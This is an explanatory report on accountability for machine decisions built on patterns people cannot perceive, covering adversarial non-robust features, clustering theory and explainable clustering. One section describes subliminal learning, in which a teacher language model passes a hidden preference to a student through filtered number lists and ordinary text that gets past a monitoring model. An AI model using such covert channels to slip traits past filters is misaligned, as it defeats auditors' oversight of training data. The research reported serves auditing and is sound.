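# Machine decisions based on patterns people cannot perceive: explanation, challenge and accountability

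## What it means for a pattern to lie beyond human perception

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that a computer model can infer a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray alone. Radiologists looking at the same image cannot, according to the paper, and doctors knew of no reliable sign of race in it.

In this report, an imperceptible pattern is a regularity that a model can use but that people, shown the same data, cannot detect above chance without special aids or training. Such patterns matter because models that learn from data now help to sort and score people in medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice. Someone who objects to a decision will usually ask for the reason, then argue that the record is wrong or that the reason is a bad one. Both arguments assume that the parties can examine what the reason refers to. That assumption fails when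 the reason refers to an imperceptible pattern, which raises the question of whether anyone can answer for the decision and how far people can still explain, appeal or supervise it.

### How models learn to sort cases

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign each case to a category or give it a score. Its makers start with past cases that carry the right answer, called the label, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The program uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for a case. It then compares the score with the label and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of rounds, the scores fit the labels fairly well, though nobody has written down a rule for producing them.

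*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes models whose training labels are past human judgements, such as teachers' essay grades, from models whose labels are outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. A model that imitates graders is trained to reproduce human decisions, although it may reach the same grades by a different route. A model that predicts outcomes is not tied to human judgement in this way and can use any regularity that improves its predictions, including one that no person has ever noticed.

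A feature is any property of the input that a model uses, whether or not people have a word for it. In a credit model, experts usually choose the features by hand, and a simple version just adds them up:

score = w₁ × (years in current job) + w₂ × (missed payments) + …

Here each w is a weight. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, by contrast, enters the computer as 50,176 brightness values, none of which means much alone. A deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations in layers, combines these values into new numbers, combines those again, and ends with a list of perhaps a few hundred or thousand numbers. That list is the representation, and the final layer computes the score from it. Training adjusts the network only to reduce the error, so a given number in the list need not correspond to "enlarged heart" or to anything else a doctor could name.

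A model can also learn spurious patterns. In the textbook chapter's example, a coach picks runners by the colour of their sneakers because the fast runners in one small group happened to wear blue. This is overfitting, and the standard protection is to test a model on cases that were not used to train it. Such a test can miss a pattern that depends on circumstances that later change. In the chapter's second example, the only supplier makes small shoes red and large shoes blue, and runners with larger feet are faster. Sneaker colour will then pass the test and predict speed quite reliably until a second supplier opens.

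Classifiers are usually measured by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. According to the textbook chapter, models in use typically reach 0.7 to 0.8; the chest X-ray models reached 0.95 or more.

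The AUC measures how well a system ranks cases, not how many mistakes it makes. Somebody still has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm, and when a condition is rare, even a system that ranks well can raise more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of 10,000 people are sick, a test that correctly identifies 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy produces 90 true alarms and 990 false ones.

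Clustering, by contrast, groups cases by measured similarity, without labels that say beforehand what the groups should be. In one common method, k-means, the analyst picks a number of groups, say five. The program places five centre points among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on which features the analyst includes, how she measures distance and how many groups she picks, and no step names the groups. A firm may then treat the members of one cluster differently. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter calls such a cluster an algorithmic group, and it need not match any group known in society.

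### Four reasons why a decision resists explanation

The term "black box" covers several problems that have different solutions. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and the gap between how large learned models work and how humans reason. Selbst and Barocas adapted her scheme in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), mainly by adding a distinction between models that are too complicated to follow and models that people can follow but cannot make sense of.

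Secrecy is the most familiar problem. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, recounts the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his result from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend on a scale of one to ten. The company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how it produced the scores. A lender with a confidential points table creates the same problem without machine learning, and a court can end it by ordering disclosure. Burrell's second form has an equally old remedy, since courts and governments routinely call in experts to read what laypeople cannot.

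A model can remain too complex to understand even after it is disclosed. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to work through. They borrow a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which is whether a person can run the model in her head from input to output. This is harder when the output changes at an uneven rate as the input changes, rises and then falls, or jumps. People also cannot picture relationships among more than three variables at once, while a model may use thousands. In the board game Go, every stone is in plain view, yet the programmers of Google's AlphaGo could not explain how it had found the strategies that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The point of one strange move in the first game became clear only later.

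A model can be simple and still baffling. Selbst and Barocas call such models "nonintuitive", and they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. That rule is easy to state, but nobody can give a sensible explanation of why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas doubt that requiring models to use causes instead of correlations would help, because the true causes of human behaviour can be just as odd. They would rather have developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

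Ohm's shopper knows what he had for breakfast, so he can at least check the facts, but a person can't do even that when the feature is imperceptible. Selbst and Barocas mention in a footnote that a network may construct features with no equivalent in human thought. They set the matter aside because, they say, models for credit and similar decisions mostly use features that experts have picked by hand. That was a fair choice for an article about credit law, but it leaves out medical images and other raw recordings, where the network makes its own features.

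An invented case separates this reason from the other three. A hospital publishes a rule that flags a scan if its left half is, on average, half a grey level brighter than its right half, on a scale of 256 levels. The rule takes no skill to follow and may have an ordinary explanation, such as a tilted detector. Yet nobody can tell by looking at a scan whether the rule applies to it. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Even if that is right, it does not settle the matter, because a person can understand a mechanism completely and still be unable to see what triggers it.

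In practice, a model can be hard to understand for several reasons at once. A model that infers race from X-rays is complex and uses something that experts cannot see, and a vendor might also keep it secret. A court order to disclose the model would then end the secrecy, but the model would still be complex and experts would still be unable to see what it uses.

### Imperceptible to whom

Whether a pattern is imperceptible depends on who is looking and with what tools. After years of training, a radiologist can see early pneumonia where a layperson sees grey smudges. The claim about race and X-rays is stronger because it concerns trained experts. Still, Banerjee and colleagues write that there are no *known* reliable signs, so someone may yet find one and teach it to others. The proper way to establish such a claim is to ask readers to sort the same images and see whether they beat chance.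 If the readers never practised the task, their failure is weak evidence about what they could learn.

Instruments further extend what people can perceive. In the invented scan, anyone with image software can raise the contrast until the two halves visibly differ, or compute the two averages. Even an expert cannot see the pattern with the naked eye, but a person with a cheap tool can detect it, and a patient's lawyer could hire such a person.

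The hard cases are those in which only the disputed model can detect the pattern. Running the model again proves nothing, because it gives the same answer. A second model, trained by other people on different data, would be a better check, but it could confirm that a usable pattern exists without revealing what the pattern is. People may therefore be able to detect a pattern with aids but not describe it, and someone challenging a decision may need to do both.

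### What it takes to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the word's frequent use as loose praise for decent institutions, and later writers on algorithms have adopted it. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and include the power to block or amend the decision itself, which is often what the affected person wants most. Bovens adds that transparency alone is not accountability, because information can be published without any particular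 forum scrutinising it.

His actor is a person or an organisation, so the hospital or the vendor may have to answer but the model cannot. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws four questions from the definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be the person who caused the harm, and can be a corporate officer or the public body that bought the system. For an X-ray model, one could name the hospital as actor, missed diagnoses as the matter and a regulator as forum without knowing what the model picks up in the image, but the hospital would then have difficulty explaining and justifying its conduct.

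Explanations provide the information needed for that duty, but different people need different kinds. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder of a system, who asks whether it works as intended, with the person affected by its decision, who asks whether the treatment is fair and what to do differently next time. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people need to know how a decision about them was made in order to challenge it. Features that people cannot perceive are therefore a bigger problem for the affected person than for the builder. An engineer can measure error rates without seeing the pattern, but a patient cannot act on being told that a texture no one can see in her scan changed her score.

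The textbook chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg in response to the objection that human minds are black boxes too. She argues that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. These reasons need not faithfully report what went on in an official's head, but other people must be able to test them. A reason based on an imperceptible feature meets that standard only where some independent instrument can test it.

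Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. In Bovens's scheme, it lets that person start the questioning and helps give the answer consequences. The textbook chapter describes an automated assessment for home care that had a field for foot problems; the assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. This mistake is easy to contest because anyone can see it once it is pointed out. A patient whom a model misjudges because of a texture people cannot see has no visible error to point out in the image. She has to argue from a second test, the later course of the illness, or the model's error rate among patients like her.

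Under human oversight, a person monitors a system's outputs and can reject, correct or stop them. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, whereas an overseer can step in before harm occurs. The overseer is also an identifiable person whom the forum can question afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues think oversight is of limited use against the danger they describe. They argue that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists would not notice, because they do not normally have patients' race on file. They limit this claim to radiologists who have only the data that the model has. An auditor with the patients' recorded race and eventual diagnoses could find the gap in error rates with a simple table, without seeing anything in the images.

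How far such evidence can justify a decision depends on the kind of decision. Chesterman notes that medicine accepts treatments whose workings remain unclear if trials show a net benefit. He considers legal decisions different because a court must assess the individual case and because the process of reaching the answer can matter as much as the answer. A score based on an imperceptible pattern might therefore be acceptable in a clinic if a good trial supported it, but unacceptable at a sentencing hearing even if it were just as accurate.

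## How a model can use a real signal that no person can see

People can miss a pattern because it is spread over a great many measurements, each almost useless by itself. A program can add up all of them, which a person cannot do by looking at the same data.

### A thousand weak measurements

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 measurements from each person in two groups, A and B. In both groups, the values of each measurement follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, but the average is 0.1 higher in group B. Within each group, the measurements are independent, so a high value on one doesn't help predict the others.

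Start with a single measurement. Pick one person at random from each group and subtract A's value from B's. The result averages 0.1. Its variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add up. Its standard deviation is therefore √2. The AUC is the chance that the result is positive:

AUC = Φ(0.1 / √2) = Φ(0.071) ≈ 0.53

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The two groups' curves overlap by 96%, so anyone who relied on this measurement to tell the groups apart would do little better than chance.

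Now add up all 1,000 values for each person. The group averages lie 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 apart. The variance of the sum is 1,000, so its standard deviation is √1000 ≈ 31.6. The gap is therefore 100 / 31.6, or 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations, and

AUC = Φ(3.16 / √2) = Φ(2.24) ≈ 0.99

The gap grows in proportion to the number of measurements, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number, because random highs and lows partly cancel. A plain sum is the best possible score here because the measurements are independent and equally informative.

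A program has to learn from examples which group has the higher average on each measurement. If it weights each measurement by the observed difference between the group averages, it reaches an AUC of about 0.75 on new people with 20 examples from each group, and about 0.94 with 200 from each. A person would have to notice a thousand differences, each a tenth of a standard deviation, and combine them in her head.

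This result depends heavily on the measurements being independent. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of r within each group, the variance of the sum rises from 1,000 to 1,000 × (1 + 999r). A correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice in any one pair, reduces the gap from 3.16 to 0.95 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.75. At 0.1, the AUC is only 0.59. Adding more measurements doesn't help much, because the gap can never exceed 0.1/√r. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a thousand of them provide far less information than a thousand independent measurements.

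Correlation between measurements can also help a model. Suppose one measurement differs by 0.1 between the groups, another does not differ, and the two have a correlation of 0.99 because they share nearly all their noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the shared noise and raises the AUC from 0.53 to 0.69, although someone who examined the measurements one at a time would have discarded the second as useless.

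### Features that a tiny change can reverse

The arithmetic proves only that such signals are possible. The best-known evidence that real data contain them comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the standard case, in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda in a way that people cannot see and a network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations tamper with patterns that help the classifier on ordinary pictures, whereas many researchers had taken such errors as a sign that networks overfit noise in their training data.

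The thousand measurements show how that could work. Lowering each of a typical group B member's values by 0.1 changes no single measurement noticeably, but it lowers her sum by 100, to the score of a typical member of group A.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is "ρ-useful", for some ρ above 0, if

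E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all cases. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is "γ-robustly useful", for some γ above 0, if

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where δ is an alteration, and the minimum is over all the alterations that an attacker may make. In words, the feature still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has done his worst. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ, even 0.

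In the clinic example, the scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.85. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, its usefulness falls to −0.85, so it indicates the wrong group. A single measurement on which the groups differ by 3.16 standard deviations also has a usefulness of 0.85, but the same attack lowers it only to 0.79. Ordinary training rewards low error, so it does not favor the robust feature over the fragile one.

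These definitions involve human perception only through the choice of permitted alterations, which researchers keep small enough that viewers hardly notice them. A non-robust feature is therefore fragile, but people may still be able to see it.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building a training set in which almost nothing else matched the labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

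1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. They gave each photograph a target category. In one version they drew the target at random. In the other they took the next category on the list, so that every dog had the target "frog".
3. They altered each photograph in 100 small steps until the classifier assigned it to the target, and capped the total change. Spread evenly over the photograph, the cap allows a change of about 2 levels per colour value, on a scale of 256.
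4. They replaced the true label with the target. A picture that anyone would call a dog now carried the label "frog".
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the procedure with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The new classifiers identified these shares of the normal test photographs correctly:

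| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because the visible content of its pictures is consistently misleading. A classifier that had learned what people see would label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. This one was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned mostly from the faint alterations, and what it learned applied to real dogs. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories behind the nine groups. A program that always answered "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with the same mix.

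Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using a classifier trained on attacked pictures to build photographs that kept mainly the features it relied on. An ordinary classifier trained on these photographs scored 85.4% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and 48.2% under a mild attack. One trained on the original photographs scored about 95% on normal photographs but only 4.5% under the same attack. The classifier trained on attacked pictures scored 90.8% on normal ones, so working without fragile features lowered its accuracy by between four and five points.

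Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that both make sense to people and describe the model faithfully. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, might consist of two pictures that look the same. In their view, developers who want understandable models have to build human preferences into training, because an explanation added afterwards would hide part of what the model uses.

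### Signal, shortcut or artefact

A more ordinary possible explanation is that the alterations contain faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a frog-like outline on the dog. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version, a sizeable share that still leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. This explanation fits the next-category version less well, because any faint trace of a frog there has to compete with a clearly visible dog.

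Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one classifier but not others, and that a new classifier learns nothing from. A classifier's sensitivity to an invisible change therefore does not prove that it has found a real signal, because the sensitivity may be a defect in that classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use a real signal from those that exploit a defect, and replicates the original finding in both the random-target and next-category versions.

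Li, Wang and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), pointing out that the original experiment tested usefulness only under supervised learning, in which a model learns from labels. They made pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained models on them in three other ways: by matching different versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. They then put a simple classifier on top of each model and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of normal accuracy with every method, while the non-robust ones kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the non-robust features kept about 65% under supervised learning but only 14% under noise removal. Li and colleagues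 conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

The comparison somewhat favors supervised learning because the non-robust features came from a supervised model. The standard of "true" usefulness also requires more than correct predictions. A hospital that uses a supervised classifier would still benefit from a feature that only supervised classifiers can exploit. The result matters more for anyone checking a disputed decision with a second model, because a model trained by a different method might miss a pattern that did help the first one.

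Buckner argues that a pattern need not be either signal or noise. It can also be an artefact, a by-product of how an instrument processes its input. A lens flare, for example, can be used to predict where the light source is, but it is not an object in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. The jagged shimmer he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a property of the forest. Non-robust features might likewise be by-products of how a network processes certain pictures. Good accuracy on new cases cannot rule this out, because artefacts can also be predictive in new cases.

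He thinks it is equally hasty to dismiss a feature because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what the investigator wants to know. For example, a lens flare is a nuisance when photographing a scene, but it helps if the photographer wants to locate the lamp.

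Buckner proposes some ways to tell the difference. One is to sort non-robust features by how they arise. He borrows the idea of an "ensemble" from Gabriel Goh, in which many features that are useless separately become useful together if they are sufficiently uncorrelated, much like the thousand measurements. He suggests that features of this type may be worth keeping. He also recommends looking for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any of their surveys, and testing whether intervening on the feature changes anything else.

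The evidence on his second test is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues used a network of one design to make mislabelled pictures, then trained that design and four others on them. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often, which suggests that different designs pick up similar features. But Li and colleagues, as described above, found that the agreement mostly disappears when the learning method changes. Present evidence therefore suggests that different networks share many non-robust features, though some capable learners would probably not find them.

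*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding from everyday photographs to medical images, where the non-robust features look like noise when researchers isolate them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unaltered photographs on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that cause errors in the standard models. A feature can therefore improve accuracy on average and still lead to a wrong decision about a particular person, even without an attacker.

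### How blind people really are

Suppose someone sees only one of the thousand measurements for each of two people, one from each group, and has to say which person belongs to group B. With an AUC of 0.53, she would be right for about 53 of every 100 pairs. She might feel that she was guessing throughout, but over 10,000 pairs an experimenter could easily distinguish her results from chance. Careful tests can therefore reveal a sensitivity that people do not know they have.

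Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial picture. According to Buckner, participants guessed well above chance for most of the pictures. In the first experiment, they preferred a random label to the machine's for only three of the 48 pictures. However, many of the pictures contained plainly visible patterns that look like nonsense, so the result does not show that people can detect faint changes to a normal photograph.

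Even the narrower result is in dispute. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and pictures. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses, using superficial cues such as colour to choose among the few answers on offer. Five further experiments varied the pictures, the answer options, the method of attack and the model's training data, and agreement fell to near chance once these factors were controlled for.

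Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, that subtle changes to natural images influence human perception as well as a network's. Such a change can make a network mistake an elephant for a clock, while a person might dismiss it as a harmless imaging flaw. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who had limited time to look.

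"Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for some non-robust features if it means the human eye does not register them at all. But none of these experiments shows that people can say what the features are or check whether a given picture contains them, which someone disputing a decision might have to do.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Language models, which learn to produce text, can pick up a signal from data even when people can read every character and find nothing relevant. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). One model, the teacher, receives a standing instruction to love an animal, such as cats. It then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the experimenters discard every answer that contains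 anything except numbers in the required format. A second copy of the original model, the student, gets further training on the remaining lists but never sees the instruction. The experimenters then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The outcome depends heavily on the training method. With 25,800 lists, Feng and colleagues found that the student named the cat 87% of the time after low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and 3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights freely, while LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. The "rank" limits how many independent directions the correction can take, and here it was 1, the tightest possible limit.

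Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had already concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks, vanished under full fine-tuning, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the standing text at the start of a conversation. A student model trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when that text was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the text was missing, compared with 8.9% before training.

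Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the weights, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly once the student had 500,000 different lists, but forty passes over the same 10,000 lists did not achieve this. They suggest that a student can memorise a few examples one by one, but with many it is simpler to imitate the teacher's whole way of producing numbers, including the preference. The effect is thus not unique to LoRA, but both groups' results confirm that whether the same lists transmit the preference can depend on how the student is trained.

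A signal can get past a filter designed to catch it and still be detectable. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher model has a preference for, say, the United Kingdom and answers everyday requests in ordinary sentences. The experimenters removed all answers that mentioned the country. They also told another language model what the target was and had it flag even subtle hints. The student model still acquired the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found slight traces of the preference in the remaining text, and that people and language models could often identify it by reading that text.

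Lists of numbers give a reader fewer clues because they contain no words that could reveal a preference. Someone with access to the teacher model can still locate the signal. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue the list differently. Nief and colleagues note that the effect disappears if the student model's training skips these positions. Even knowing where the signal lies, a person cannot read a preference for cats in the numbers.

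Cloud and colleagues held that number lists carry a preference only between models with the same starting point. One proposed explanation is that a model's internal numbers link unrelated words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Learning those numbers would then make a student model favour owls only if it had the same links. The condition now looks like a strong tendency with exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transmission between models with different starting points, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transmission across models is possible when the teacher answers a wide range of requests.

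This makes the signal different from the non-robust features in photographs, which classifiers of various designs can use. The number lists' effect depends largely on the student's original weights, so an auditor who receives only the lists lacks part of what she needs. Feng and colleagues therefore advise auditors of machine-generated data to consider how developers will train on it.

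## Whether a machine-made cluster is real and can be described

Clustering has no right answer to check against, unlike the experiments with mislabelled photographs, where a classifier either recognised a real dog or did not. Nobody can therefore count its mistakes, and a person who thinks she is in the wrong group first has to work out how to judge whether a grouping is correct.

### Four people and a change of units

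Suppose an analyst wants to divide these four people into two groups:

| | Age | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 160 cm |
| Ben | 30 | 185 cm |
| Cora | 50 | 160 cm |
| Dan | 50 | 185 cm |

She uses k-means, which searches for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances from each person to the centre of their group. If a group consists of two people a distance D apart, the centre lies halfway between them, so the pair contributes 2 × (D/2)² = D²/2 to the sum, and two such pairs contribute D².

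If the analyst records height in metres, Ana and Ben are 0.25 apart, while Ana and Cora are 20 apart. K-means chooses the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances between people and the centre of their group. That sum is 0.25² = 0.0625 for grouping by age and 20² = 400 for grouping by height, so k-means groups by age and puts Ben with Ana. If the analyst records height in centimetres, the sum for grouping by age becomes 25² = 625, while the sum for grouping by height is still 400. K-means now puts Ben with Dan, although Ben's age and height have not changed.

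The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, so that units no longer matter. In this case the squared distances within groups then add up to 4 for both groupings, so k-means does not favour either. This remedy also assumes that every variable is equally important. If the analyst adds years since leaving school, which rises in step with age, she in effect counts age twice, and the total rises to 8 for grouping by height but stays at 4 for grouping by age.

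She also has to choose the number of groups, and she can't do this by minimising the cost alone, because adding groups never raises it. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes a common rule, the elbow method, which picks the number of groups that reduces the cost by the largest factor compared with one group fewer. With heights in centimetres, the cost is 1,025 for one group, 400 for two and 200 for three. The second group divides the cost by about 2.6 and the third by 2, so the rule picks two. But the rule only covers numbers from two up to one less than the number of people, so a firm that builds advertising audiences this way will always find groups, even if there are none.

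### Three reasonable conditions that conflict

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) sets out three conditions that a clustering method might be expected to meet, and proves that no method can meet all three. The proof assumes that the method knows only the distances between people.

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the groups.
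- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the people into groups, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

The first two conditions already conflict when there are only two people. Richness requires that the two be grouped together at some distance and separated at another. But any distance is a multiple of any other, so scale invariance requires the same grouping at both.

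With more people, the conflict also involves consistency. Richness means that some distances among four people produce two pairs. Consistency then requires the same pairs whenever distances are small enough within pairs and large enough between them, say at most 1 within and at least 10 between. Richness also means that some other distances leave everyone alone, and consistency then requires everyone to stay alone whenever all distances are large enough, say at least 5. If the members of each pair are 1 apart and the pairs are 10 apart, the method has to return the two pairs. Multiplying every distance by five makes the smallest distance 5, so the method has to leave everyone alone, but scale invariance requires the grouping to stay the same.

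Kleinberg showed that a method can meet any two of the three conditions. His example was single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two nearest groups until a stopping rule applies. It fails only richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, only scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

K-means also violates consistency. Kleinberg's proof starts with a large group and a small one, and k-means finds both. The proof then shrinks the distances within each half of the large group. K-means now puts one centre in each half and assigns the members of the small group to the nearer centre. The small group is no longer a separate cluster, even though no distance involving its members has changed. A person's group can therefore depend on changes in other people's data.

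Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg framed the problem. They think a helpful change should not make the existing grouping worse, but that the grouping need not remain the best one. For example, if six groups lie in three pairs and the pairs move far apart, three groups may describe the data better than six. They therefore restate the conditions so that they apply to a measure of quality, which scores a given grouping, and prove that the restated conditions are compatible. One such measure divides each person's distance from the nearest centre by their distance from the second nearest and averages the results, with a lower average meaning a better grouping.

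This answers the theorem but does not help Ben. If the centres are members of the groups, as Ackerman and Ben-David require, grouping by age gets a nearly perfect score of about 0.01 when heights are in metres. When heights are in centimetres, grouping by height scores best, at 0.62. The measure can compare groupings once someone has fixed the distances, but it cannot show that the distances were sensible. Kleinberg's scale invariance doesn't cover this case because it concerns stretching all distances equally, and changing the unit of height stretches only one variable.

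Cohen-Addad and colleagues consider the restated consistency condition too weak. They require the best grouping to stay the same unless the number of groups picked by the elbow method changes. Single linkage always meets their conditions. They prove the same for k-means only when the groups are similar in size and each person is more than 5.3 times as far from every other group's centre as from the centre of their own group. The proof adds little when groups are that distinct, and data about people will often not contain such groups.

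Kleinberg's theorem means that choosing a clustering method also involves choosing which condition to give up. An organisation that treats people differently by cluster should be able to defend that choice and its choice of units. The theorem does not prove that any particular cluster is unreal, and whether the law protects a cluster's members is a separate question.

### Describing clusters with a few questions

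Someone who is told only that she is in cluster 7 cannot check whether she belongs there. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed defining clusters by a small decision tree. Each question in the tree concerns one variable, such as "Is the person over 45?" or "Did the person miss more than two payments?", and each final branch is a cluster. A tree with ten clusters has nine questions, so it uses at most nine variables, however many the data contain.

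Such a tree can only draw boundaries along single variables, so it usually fits the data less well. The "price of explainability" is the worst-case ratio of the best tree's clustering error to that of the best unrestricted clustering. The 2020 paper proved an upper limit on this ratio that grows in proportion to the number of clusters, k, for k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up plain distances instead of squared ones. For k-means, the limit grows with k². The paper also showed that a standard decision tree trained to reproduce the cluster labels can have an arbitrarily large clustering error, because the training rewards correct labels and ignores how far a misplaced person ends up from her new centre.

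Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, lowered the limit for k-medians to

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

For ten clusters, the limit is 1 + 2.83 = 3.83, so every data set has a tree whose clustering cost is at most 3.83 times that of the best unrestricted clustering. For many data sets, the ratio will be lower. Gupta and colleagues also proved that this limit is nearly the best possible when there are many clusters. For k-means, they bounded the worst-case ratio between a constant multiple of k and a constant multiple of k × ln ln k, which is much higher than for k-medians when k is large.

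Gupta and colleagues proved the k-medians limit for a simple method that earlier researchers had proposed. The method starts from an ordinary clustering and draws random cuts, each on one variable, keeping those that separate at least two of the remaining centres, until every centre has its own branch. Suppose a woman is at a distance of 1 from her own centre and 100 from each of nine others, and each centre differs from her in a different variable. Each cut separates her from one centre, and the chance of it being a particular centre is proportional to that centre's distance from her. The first cut has a 1/901 chance of separating her from her own centre. If it doesn't, the second has a 1/801 chance, and so on up to 1/101. Overall, she has a 2.8% chance of being separated from her own centre and ending up 100 away from her new one. Her expected distance is therefore about 3.75, close to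 the limit.

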